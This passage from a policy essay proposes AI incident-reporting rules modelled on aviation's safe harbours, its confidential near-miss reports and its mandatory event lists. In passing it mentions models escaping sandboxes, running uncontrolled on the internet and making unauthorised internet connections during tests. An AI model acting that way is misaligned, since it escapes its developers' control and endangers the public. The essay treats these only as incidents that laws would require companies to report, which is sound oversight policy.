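Another option is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from penalties for problems it promptly reports and fixes. American aviation has used this approach for decades. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's voluntary disclosure programme, an airline can usually avoid a civil penalty if it quickly reports its own violation and corrects the cause. An AI version should protect the company from the regulator's fine but leave victims free to sue. It should also exclude concealment and repeated failures, so that a company can't keep avoiding fines by reporting the same hole in its sandbox without fixing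 it.

Aviation also has a confidential system for reporting near misses. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally can't use these reports to punish the people who wrote them, unless they involve accidents or crimes. People are more willing to report to NASA because it has no power to punish pilots.

Confidential incident reporting would be harder to copy for AI because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company had filed an anonymous report. An official also can't stop a dangerous test without knowing who is running it. Confidential reports would therefore suit incidents that are over and harmed nobody outside the company. A model still running uncontrolled on the internet would require an immediate report that names the developer.

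Aviation rules make a similar distinction. Aircraft operators must immediately report certain serious events to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. These events include an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. Because the rule lists the events, the operator doesn't have to decide whether a fire materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. An AI law could include an unauthorised internet connection during a test on a similar list. Under such a law, OpenAI's time limit for reporting would have started in May.
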